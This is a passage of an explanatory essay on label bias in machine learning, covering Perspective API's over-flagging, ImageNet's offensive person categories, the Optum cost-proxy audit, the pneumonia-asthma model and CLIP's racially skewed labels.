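| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

The rates are so high partly because these sentences had already set off at least one older filter. The gaps might also reflect real differences in what the sentences contained. But two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the text the models flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences the systems disagreed on, so that figure probably overstates the error rate for web text in general.

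### Is over-flagging the price of catching abuse?

Perspective's defenders can argue that any filter has to make some mistakes, and that holding a harmless comment for a moderator does less damage than letting a threat through. Jigsaw advised websites against fully automating moderation. MIT Technology Review criticized the software but thought it could speed up moderators' work by flagging extreme cases.

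Applying the expected-cost rule to Perspective's scores requires correcting them first. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Jigsaw normalized the scores on data that was half toxic, but only 8% of comments in Borkan and colleagues' collection were toxic. If the scores are otherwise well calibrated, a score of 0.7 in that collection corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3 × 0.08/0.92, or about 0.20, which is a 17% chance that the comment is toxic. Hiding every comment above 0.7, a threshold some researchers have used, therefore makes sense only if missing a toxic comment is at least about five times as bad as hiding a harmless one. That may be reasonable for threats but is hard to justify for rudeness.

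For any one classifier, the choice of threshold does trade one error against the other. It doesn't follow that a service that flags more harmless comments will catch more abuse than its competitors. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial services in 2024. These are the error rates on Civil Comments, the collection that Borkan and colleagues released, and on SBIC, a set of real posts in which the hatred is often implicit:

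| Service | Civil Comments, harmless flagged | Civil Comments, hateful missed | SBIC, harmless flagged | SBIC, hateful missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |

Google's general text service fits the defense, since it missed little on Civil Comments but flagged most of the harmless comments. The other services fit it less well. On SBIC, Amazon flagged fewer harmless posts than Perspective and missed less than half as many hateful ones. On Civil Comments, Amazon made fewer errors of both kinds than OpenAI and Microsoft. So a website could sometimes reduce both kinds of error by switching services.

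Reliance on identity words helps explain why the same services both flag harmless text and miss hateful text. *Lost in Moderation* found that "gay", "jews" and "muslim" were among the words that got harmless text flagged, while friendly words such as "lucky" and "health" helped hateful text get through. The services were also more likely to miss hateful posts that didn't name their target in the usual way. A classifier that relied less on such words could make fewer errors of both kinds, as Dixon and colleagues' did on their template sentences.

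The defense also has to account for which people the errors harm. In Sap and colleagues' test, inoffensive tweets in African American English were about five times as likely as others to be labeled offensive. How much this harms people depends on what a website does with the score. Dixon and colleagues note that if a site deletes comments above a threshold, the bias makes it harder to discuss gay people's lives there. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish those they approve, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others. Because these studies didn't measure what websites did with the scores and labels, they don't show how many harmless comments disappeared.

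## ImageNet's labels for people

Many of the labels in the photo collection ImageNet were unsuitable. This was a more basic problem than Perspective's, which had a sensible label, "toxic", but learned it from lopsided examples. The full ImageNet collection had about 14 million photos in 21,841 categories. Of these, 2,832 were for people, including "loser", "hypocrite" and "kleptomaniac". Most researchers train on only a subset of 1.2 million photos in 1,000 categories.

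### From a dictionary to a label set

ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building in 1985. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into one entry and arranges the entries in a hierarchy, so that a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. This works well for animals and furniture, but WordNet records English as people use it, so the entries under "person" include slurs and words for moral failings alongside "beekeeper" and "skier".

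*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), the ImageNet team's review of its own work, describes how the team filled the categories. Software entered each category's words into image search engines. Only about 10% of the results from such engines were correct, so the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check them. The workers saw a category's name and definition with a set of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that matched. More than 50,000 workers checked over 160 million pictures. They sorted an average of 50 a minute, according to Crawford and Paglen's *Excavating AI* (2019).

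These checks could remove a picture of a car from "kleptomaniac", but not the category itself. The team asked workers whether a picture fitted the label, but not whether a photo could show such a thing at all. It required more workers to agree on the harder categories, which left those categories with fewer pictures, but a category survived if any pictures passed. Yang and colleagues add that people tend to answer "yes" when asked whether a picture shows something. Search engines also favor the most distinctive pictures. The category "Bahamian", for instance, mostly showed people in traditional costumes that Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

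The team had tried to screen the words in 2009 by dropping every entry that WordNet's definitions marked as offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur, but WordNet had not marked every offensive word. Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses under "loser", a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob" and a young woman on a beach towel under "kleptomaniac". This is a specification failure, since more training would only make a classifier better at reproducing the workers' guesses.

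### ImageNet Roulette

In September 2019, many people saw these labels for the first time through ImageNet Roulette, a website by the artist Trevor Paglen and the AI researcher Kate Crawford. It accompanied their exhibition in Milan about the pictures used to train AI. Visitors uploaded a selfie, the software looked for a face, and a classifier trained only on ImageNet's person categories labeled it.

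Some results were harmless or funny. Newcomb (2019), in *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I.*, reported that the site called Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, a "demagogue". People with darker skin posted results such as "convict" and "first offender". Silicon Republic reported that the site gave two anti-Asian slurs to Julia Carrie Wong, a technology reporter. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, quoted a Black user who got only words for Black people, some of them offensive, whatever picture they uploaded.

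Nobody published a count of the labels by skin color, and people had more reason to post a shocking result than a dull one, so we can't tell from the site how often such a classifier would give people insulting labels, or who would get them most often. The site was also not a commercial product. Paglen's *ImageNet Roulette* calls it a "provocation", and its makers chose the person categories because they expected bad results. A company that wanted to avoid embarrassment would at least have set a minimum confidence score, but the site returned a label for every picture, even if it found no face. It had 2,395 labels to choose from, according to Barber's *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* (2019), so in theory a label could rank first with a confidence score just above 0.04%.

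ImageNet's creators replied that researchers rarely used the person categories. The 1,000-category subset they had chosen for an annual competition has only three: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. That is a fair defense of most models trained on ImageNet at the time, but it doesn't explain why the other labels had stayed online for ten years. Paglen told Barber that the people who build such collections "seem to have had no idea what's in them".

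### The team's review

On September 17, 2019, five days after the exhibition opened, the ImageNet team announced that it would remove about 600,000 pictures of people. Yang and colleagues had begun their review a year earlier and had disabled downloads of the full collection in January 2019. The art project therefore can't have started the review, although Ruiz's headline suggests that it prompted the removal. The publicity may have affected when the team spoke up. The team had not made clear to outsiders why it disabled the downloads. Barber spoke to a graduate student who had asked the team for the data that year, got no reply and assumed the website had technical problems.

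The review sorted the person categories in two steps:

| Result | Categories | Pictures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | slurs, orphan, Zen Buddhist |
| safe, but hard to depict | 1,081 | 443,547 | job candidate, vegetarian, hobbyist |
| safe and possible to depict | 158 | 133,697 | skier, cashier, beekeeper |

In the first step, 12 graduate students from the team's department flagged any label that might offend. They came from four countries and included men and women of several racial groups. Earlier studies had rated offensive language on scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, but the team marked anything above the lowest level "unsafe" because it wanted to exclude every doubtful label. Ruiz reports that the unsafe labels consist of 438 that are offensive in any context and 1,155 "sensitive" ones, such as words for religion or sexual orientation, which may offend if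 misapplied.

The second step measured "imageability", a term from psychology for how easily a word brings a picture to mind. Mechanical Turk workers rated each of the 1,239 remaining categories from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). The team mixed in 20 questions with obvious answers and discarded the ratings of workers who did badly on them. It then averaged the remaining ratings and recommended dropping every category that scored below 4. The median score was 2.60. "Rock star" scored 4.86, "bookworm" 3.77 and "hobbyist" 1.20.

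This score is itself a proxy. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a photo can show that someone belongs to a category, but they measured whether people can picture an example, a difference they acknowledge. "Daughter" got a perfect 5.0, perhaps because many raters have one, but a photo can't show that a particular girl or woman is a daughter in any useful sense. Unfamiliarity lowered other scores. "Cotter", a kind of Scottish peasant, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36.

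The team also tested whether a classifier is more accurate on imageable categories. It trained a neural network on 143 of the safe categories, using 700 pictures of each, and tested it on another 200 of each. Accuracy was 63.8% for the imageable categories and 53.0% for the others. The correlation between a category's imageability and its accuracy was 0.23, so imageability accounts for about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

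One of the exceptions shows why ordinary testing would not have exposed the bad labels. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, scored 2.5 for imageability, but the network got 89% of its test pictures right. The search engines had returned pictures of ancient artifacts, many of which did not depict people, and the workers had accepted them. The network learned to recognize old objects, and it scored well because the test pictures had come from the same searches. A classifier could score just as well on "kleptomaniac" if the pictures under that label looked alike.

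### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

Another collection built on WordNet had even fewer safeguards. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and New York University made 80 Million Tiny Images by searching the web for more than 53,000 WordNet nouns. It held 79.3 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels.

Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found slurs among the labels in 80 Million Tiny Images. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 pictures were labeled with the N-word. Other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". The collection also contained photos taken up women's skirts without their consent. After journalists reported the audit, the creators apologized, took the collection offline permanently and asked everyone to delete their copies.

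The creators could have deleted the offensive categories in an afternoon, but any abusive pictures filed under harmless words would have remained, and they doubted that people could find those by eye. Their statement, which *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) quotes, says that the collection is too large, and its pictures too small, for people to recognize the contents easily. Checking every picture once at the pace of ImageNet's workers would have taken about 26,000 hours, and a reviewer might still not have been able to tell what a picture of 1,024 pixels showed.

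Withdrawal didn't stop people from using the data. In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe cite a study of three retracted collections, including Tiny Images, that found hundreds of uses in published papers months after the retractions. They argue that retraction is often the easiest response and does little about the underlying problems, although two of them had written the audit that led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images. Crawford and Paglen also object to making datasets disappear, because researchers can then no longer trace where the labels have spread. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that there is no standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset and creators often give no reason or instructions. The creators of Tiny Images gave both, so clearer announcements alone may not solve the problem.

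Other collections had copied the same words. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of ImageNet's 1,593 unsafe categories, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy", in a collection from the Chinese company Tencent. CIFAR-10 is a subset of Tiny Images, but its makers relabelled the pictures using only harmless categories.

### Can anyone clean up such a list?

Yang and colleagues think some labels for people are worth keeping. Pool-safety software, for example, has to recognize swimmers. They stress that "safe" means only that a label's wording isn't offensive, and that whether it is right to apply the label to people depends on the use.

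Crawford and Paglen reject the idea that deleting offensive terms can fix such a collection. They think it rests on the same assumption as physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading people's character from their faces. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined the 158 categories that survived and found much to support this criticism. "Rapper" contained only pictures of Black men. "Friend" and "stranger" remained, although each describes a relationship that the photo doesn't show. The clean-up also left in 25,593 pictures from deleted categories because they had a second label. Some pictures of a "cover girl" were now only under "G-string".

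Better pictures could correct some of these faults, but Luccioni and Crawford's main objection would remain. They call the practice automated essentialism, meaning that it treats a person's identity as fixed and assumes software can read it from their appearance. A woman holding a child may not be the child's mother, and someone playing a piano may not be a musician.

This objection is very strong for words about character, family or religion, which make up most of what the team deleted. It is weaker for things people visibly do. A photo can show that someone is skiing, and a label for that needn't claim anything about who they are. Yang and colleagues ask whether "basketball player" should similarly become a label for a person interacting with a basketball. If ImageNet had labelled activities and objects this way, much of the dispute would disappear, but not the complaint that nobody in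 the pictures had agreed to be included.

Refusing to sort people by appearance at all would also make some audits impossible. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit depended on sorting faces by skin type and gender, and Yang and colleagues did something similar to measure which groups ImageNet left out. Luccioni and Crawford point to a better method for new collections. The people in Casual Conversations agreed to take part, were paid and stated their own age and gender. Auditors of old collections usually can't do this because they have no practical way to ask the people in the pictures.

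### Which models still use the old categories

In March 2021, the ImageNet team released a version of the full collection without the deleted categories. The team also offered a version of the 1,000-category subset with blurred faces, but left the categories in that subset unchanged (ImageNet, 2021).

Few developers seem to have switched to the cleaned collection. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in timm, a popular library of ready-trained image models, and found only one trained on it, although 20 of the models were newer than the clean-up. Of the rest, 24 were trained on the 2011 version, 38 on in-house copies at Google and Microsoft that kept the old person categories, and two on a trimmed version without the rarest categories.

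Developers mostly use these models as a starting point. They replace the final layer, which produces the labels, and train the network on a new label set, so the resulting model can't label anyone a "kleptomaniac". Anyone who keeps the original final layer can still get the old labels. The rest of the network is still affected by having learned to tell "snobs" from "debtors", but the survey didn't measure whether this makes later products worse.

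Researchers were still using models trained on the full collection in 2025, when *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* included some in its tests. Because the older models remain easy to copy, some people are probably still using them in 2026. Much current research, including *Pristine Models* (2026), uses only the 1,000-category subset, whose only categories for people are scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. Many newer models learn from web pictures and their captions, which can introduce insults even without WordNet's labels. Luccioni and Crawford had no way to find out how many companies had trained commercial products on the old categories.

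## Hospital models that ranked sick patients as low risk

Hospitals use models that score patients' risk to help decide who should get extra care. In two well-studied cases, the scores were too low for some very sick patients, even though the models predicted their labels well. One model's label was the cost of a patient's care, which is a poor measure of illness. The other model's label was whether a patient died, which depended partly on the treatment the patient received.

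### The care-management algorithm

Many US health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such tools cover about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*.

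Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its output, the label it predicted and the patients' later medical records, whereas outside auditors usually see only a product's output. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm scored each patient from the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

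At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than white patients with the same score.

To measure the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a program without it. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better algorithm would not necessarily select 46.5% Black patients, because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses, which are not available to any algorithm in advance, and never brought in sicker white patients from below the cut-off.

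The gap arose because the algorithm was trained to predict total medical spending in the coming year, which it did well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among people with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers to care, such as transport, work and child care, as well as distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

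Black patients cost more on average than white patients, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. But the difference was smaller than their illnesses would suggest, so a simple comparison of average spending would have been misleading.

### The gap between the proxy and the target

Let Y be the target, meaning what the makers care about, and Y′ the proxy label. With enough data and a standard loss function, a model that predicts a number from features x comes close to

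f(x) = E[Y′ | x]

which is the average of the proxy among people with those features. The makers want E[Y | x], the average of the target. For members of group g, the average error is

b_g(x) = E[Y′ | x] − E[Y | x, g]

More training data doesn't reduce this difference, just as it didn't help in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. The model still ranks people correctly if the error is the same for everyone, but not if it varies. If the error is larger for one group, the ranking can put that whole group at a disadvantage.

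Suppose two groups each have 300 sick patients, and measure need by what a year of proper care would cost. People in group A get 90% of the care they need, and people in group B get 60%. A model predicts everyone's spending perfectly:

| Care needed | Predicted spending, A | Error, A | Predicted spending, B | Error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | $7,200 | −$800 | $4,800 | −$3,200 |
| $12,000 | $10,800 | −$1,200 | $7,200 | −$4,800 |
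| $16,000 | $14,400 | −$1,600 | $9,600 | −$6,400 |

If each row has 100 patients from each group and the program takes everyone above $9,000, it selects 200 people from A and 100 from B. Those from A need $14,000 of care on average and those from B need $16,000, so those from B are sicker, as Black patients were in the audit. Selecting the 300 people with the greatest need would take 150 from each group if ties were split evenly. Yet the correlation between predicted spending and need is 0.80, which could easily persuade a developer that spending is a good proxy. If both groups got 75% of the care they needed, every prediction would be too low, but the program would select the people who needed the most care.

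Leaving race out of the model doesn't solve this, because past spending carries much of the same information. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding such features can make a model worse. If two patients have the same diagnoses but one cost half as much last year, that patient will probably cost less next year too, but isn't necessarily healthier and may be going without treatment. For models in which a feature has a linear effect, they prove that developers should drop the feature if, with the other features held fixed, its correlations with the proxy and the target have opposite signs, or if it has no correlation with the target.

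Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released. They trained two models to predict future costs. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described current health, without past costs or demographics. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. A developer who tested both models only on how well they predicted costs would probably choose the larger one.

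### Training on a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label, and tested them on patients not used in training. The table shows the share of all costs and illnesses that belonged to the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of those selected |
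|---|---|---|---|---|
| total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the patients ranked highest risk. These patients accounted for less of the total spending than the cost model's top patients, but for almost as much of the avoidable spending. Care-management programs mostly work by preventing medical crises, and they increase some other costs, such as primary care. A hospital that wanted to save money would therefore have had little reason to prefer predicting total costs over chronic conditions, and predicting avoidable costs would have served it better than either.

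The algorithm's maker repeated the audit on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, the company then tried a label that combined health with cost, without adding race to the model or inventing a new training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

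### The case for predicting costs

The product was Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's Optum division. In October 2019, New York regulators told the company to show that the product wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). This is true, but it only shows that the model worked as designed, and hospitals were using the scores for a different purpose, to find people who needed help.

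According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were meant to combine the cost model with other information, above all the doctor's expertise. But in Obermeyer and colleagues' data, doctors corrected very little of the bias. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

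A better defense of the cost label is that every label is a proxy, and spending is at least well measured. Insurers record it for everyone in the same unit, whereas health has many dimensions and no single accurate measure. Obermeyer and colleagues accept most of this, calling cost a reasonable choice and noting that it was standard across the industry. But they argue that spending is a precise record of something distorted by inequality, financial incentives and inefficiency. Kusner and Loftus argue more bluntly, in a commentary included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that treatment people can't get is, by definition, cheaper. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use, without testing whether use is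 a fair substitute for need.

The number of chronic conditions has a similar weakness, because a condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* points out that recorded diagnoses can depend on clinicians' judgment and scarce resources as well as on disease. If Black patients' illnesses go undiagnosed more often, the true gap is larger than the audit suggests. The blood tests partly avoid this problem because they don't rely on a doctor's opinion, but only people who get tested have results.

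The defenders are right that no label is perfect, but some labels suit a particular purpose much better than others. A hospital can compare several imperfect labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and the comparison is most informative when the labels have different flaws. If the choice of label greatly changes who gets help, the hospital has to justify it by the program's purpose, which is a much stronger reason than how easy the label is to measure.

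### Asthma and pneumonia

An older case shows that even a label with almost no recording errors can be a bad proxy. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project in which researchers from several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the programs they tested learned simple if-then rules, including a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

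Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients, but only because they got better care. Doctors knew that pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma, so they usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk when deciding whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' death rate.

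Here the proxy was death after the care patients received, while the target was death if they stayed at home. To use invented numbers, suppose that 5% of asthma patients die after intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model that learns the 5% figure understates the risk of sending them home by 20 percentage points. Good treatment made these patients look safer than they were, whereas in the care-management case too little treatment kept sick patients' costs low.

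Held-out accuracy couldn't reveal the error, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on 4,352, and doctors had given the asthma patients in both sets the same special care. With the invented numbers, a model that gives every asthma patient a 5% risk has an average cross-entropy loss of 0.20 on the asthma patients in the test set. A model that gives them a 25% risk, which is correct for treatment at home, has a loss of 0.34. The dangerous model therefore scores better, and a larger test set from the same hospitals would make that result more certain.

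The most accurate models in the original project were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC, the measure of ranking that Dixon and colleagues used for comments, was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. But the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients. They assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have fixed that, for instance by deleting the asthma feature, but they had no good way to find other patterns like it. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got especially aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowered risk. Logistic regression had learned the same asthma pattern, but the researchers could see its weight and change it.

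### What a readable model can reveal

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a more accurate type of readable model. It computes the probability of death, p, from a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features. An increase of 1 in the sum multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The pneumonia model had 46 single features and 10 pairs, few enough for a doctor to look at every graph.

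The model again learned that asthma lowered the risk, and its graph showed this plainly. A doctor could set the asthma term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which researchers in the 1990s project hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive treatment, but they recommend investigating before changing anything.

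Making the model readable didn't make it less accurate. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two less readable methods. The comparison left out neural networks, which had earlier scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the same data.

Caruana (2017) later argued in a talk that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, isn't safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. The asthma case supports this, but it also suggests how much the check depends on the expert. Doctors noticed the asthma term because it contradicted something they already knew. A readable version of the care-management algorithm might have looked sensible, with more diagnoses and higher past costs both predicting higher future costs. A reader would have had to question the use of future cost as the label to find the problem.

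A model can also have too many terms for anyone to check carefully. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicted which patients would soon return to the hospital, had more than 4,000. The researchers also warn that the graphs show correlations, not causes, and can change when developers add or remove features. Even an obvious error can be hard to repair well. Developers can't tell from the pneumonia records how far to raise the asthma term, because the records contain few, if any, comparable patients who stayed at home.

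### Choosing and auditing the target

Researchers have since tried to make checking the label routine. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has reviewers check whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. This check requires data, and in several papers from 2025 and 2026, researchers looked for ways to do it with as little data as possible.

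*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tests AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels before building a full model. On the care-management data, AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, balanced by race, to identify the least biased label among total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions. A hospital could do this with few resources, but it would help only if at least one of the candidate labels is a good one.

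Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, examined finished models instead. They converted the care-management score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and applied it to 48,784 synthetic patient-years. The average prediction was 1.35 conditions, very close to the observed average of 1.36. But when they grouped similar patients, the predictions were too low by 0.78 conditions for the sickest third and too high for everyone else.

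This helps explain the racial gap, which had two parts. Black patients were more likely to be in the sickest group, where the score was too low for both races. That group included 49% of Black patients' records and 33% of white patients' records. Within it, the score also underestimated the number of conditions by 0.61 more for Black patients than for white patients. A model trained on the number of conditions had no detectable error in any group of similar patients, although a small overall racial gap of 0.13 conditions remained. The audit also found that a model trained on costs overestimated the number of conditions by 0.73 more for women than for men, a problem that a check by race alone would miss.

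Modenesi and colleagues could find these errors only because the data included a better label than cost. As they point out, an audit that uses the recorded outcome can't detect bias in that outcome. If they had compared the score with spending, as its maker did, they would have had little reason to object to it.

Better labels are often expensive. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) reports that an expert needs 2 to 15 minutes to label one medical image. It proposes combining a small set of checked records with a large set of unchecked ones to estimate the gaps between groups more precisely. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also suggest measuring the true target for a small sample. Even if the sample is too small to train a model, it can help developers decide which features to leave out.

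Some developers try to correct a biased label by reweighting the data or adjusting the loss function. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) objects that these corrections rely on strong assumptions, which may be false, about how the bias got into the labels. It also notes that the target can often be observed only for an unrepresentative part of the population. The pneumonia case is an extreme example, because measuring the target directly would require sending asthma patients home at random and counting the deaths, which no hospital could ethically do.

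## Whether newer image models still make the mistake

Researchers have looked for the "Gorillas" error in newer image models by offering them animal labels for photos of people. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP chose such a label for about one in seven photos of Black people. Similar models trained later almost never did so on portraits, but some labeled most Black men "criminal". A test published in October 2026 still found a link between Black people and the word "monkey" in one model.

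### CLIP and the missing label

Google's 2013 photo search had a fixed set of 1,100 labels, while CLIP lets users type in the labels they want. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with text. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the two lists similar when the picture and text belong together. To classify a photo, a developer writes a phrase for each label, such as "a photo of a dog". The program measures how similar each phrase's list is to the photo's, multiplies the similarities by 100 and uses softmax to convert them to probabilities.

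Multiplying by 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in confidence. Suppose a photo of a child has a similarity of 0.25 with "animal" and 0.22 with the only label for a person. The gap becomes 3, and exp(3) is about 20, so "animal" gets a confidence score of 0.95. If the developer keeps the same model and photo but adds the label "child", which has a similarity of 0.27, "child" gets 0.88 and "animal" falls to 0.12.

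OpenAI found an effect like this in its own tests. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating CLIP*, had the model classify 10,000 photos from FairFace, a collection of faces sorted by perceived race, gender and age. They offered it 14 labels that combined a race with a gender, four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three about crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave 4.9% of all the photos a non-human label. The rates differed widely by race:

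| Group | Non-human labels | Crime-related labels |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4% | 16.4% |
| Indian | 7.6% | 24.4% |
| White | 5.5% | 24.9% |
| Latino | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0% | 19.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| East Asian | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP gave Black people non-human labels almost twice as often as the next-highest group. Agarwal and colleagues report the four non-human labels together, so it is unclear how often CLIP chose "gorilla" rather than the milder "animal". Crime labels, by contrast, went most often to white and Indian people, and to men more often than women (16.5% against 9.8%).

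CLIP mislabeled people aged 20 or under more often than any other age group, giving 14% of them a non-human label and about 18% a crime label. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that adding "child" to the list of labels reduced the combined rate of non-human and crime labels from 35.0% to 4.3% for children aged 3 to 9, and from 29.5% to 14.7% for those aged 10 to 19. For adults, the rate fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

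Most of the errors on young children therefore came from the label set, which had no label for children. The racial gap needs another explanation, because the set did include labels for Black men and Black women.

An ordinary accuracy test would have missed these errors, because CLIP identified gender correctly for more than 95% of the people in every racial group in FairFace.

The labels also depended on the threshold. Agarwal and colleagues tested CLIP on photos of members of the US Congress, with 300 occupations as possible labels. At a threshold of 4%, the most likely labels were "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. An even split across 300 labels would give each one 0.33%, so a 0.5% threshold accepts labels that score only slightly higher than that.

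With an open label set, the person who writes the list of labels decides part of how the model classifies images, usually after its makers have finished testing it. CLIP will score any photo against "kleptomaniac", a label that ImageNet's curators could delete from their collection but OpenAI can't delete from lists other developers have yet to write. A developer who leaves "child" out of a photo sorter's labels recreates the failure that OpenAI found. Open label sets also make some repairs easy once someone notices that a word is missing. Adding "child" removed most of the errors on young children without any retraining.

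### Training on more pictures from the web

Models with CLIP's design can largely avoid giving people non-human labels. *DataComp* (2023), a project on choosing better training pictures, repeated OpenAI's test on its own best models, and no group got non-human labels more than 0.1% of the time. Some of these models had learned from pictures with blurred faces. They were still bad at other judgments about people, and on FairFace they mistook 20.7% of Black men for women.

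Two studies tested whether more training data makes such models better or worse. Both used OpenCLIP, a set of freely available models built like CLIP. Some were trained on LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and others on LAION-2B-en, which has 2.3 billion. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested one large model design. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) added smaller designs, for 14 models in all.

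The photos came from the Chicago Face Database, which contains pictures of 597 paid participants in matching grey T-shirts under the same lighting. The participants stated their own race and gender. The researchers gave the models OpenAI's seven insulting labels plus "human being" as the possible labels.

The models almost never chose the non-human labels. The 2024 abstract reports that these became less likely with more data, but they were so rare already that no such label's rate changed by more than two percentage points in any group. "Criminal" was far more common. These are the shares of men who got that label:

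| Model | Training pairs | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
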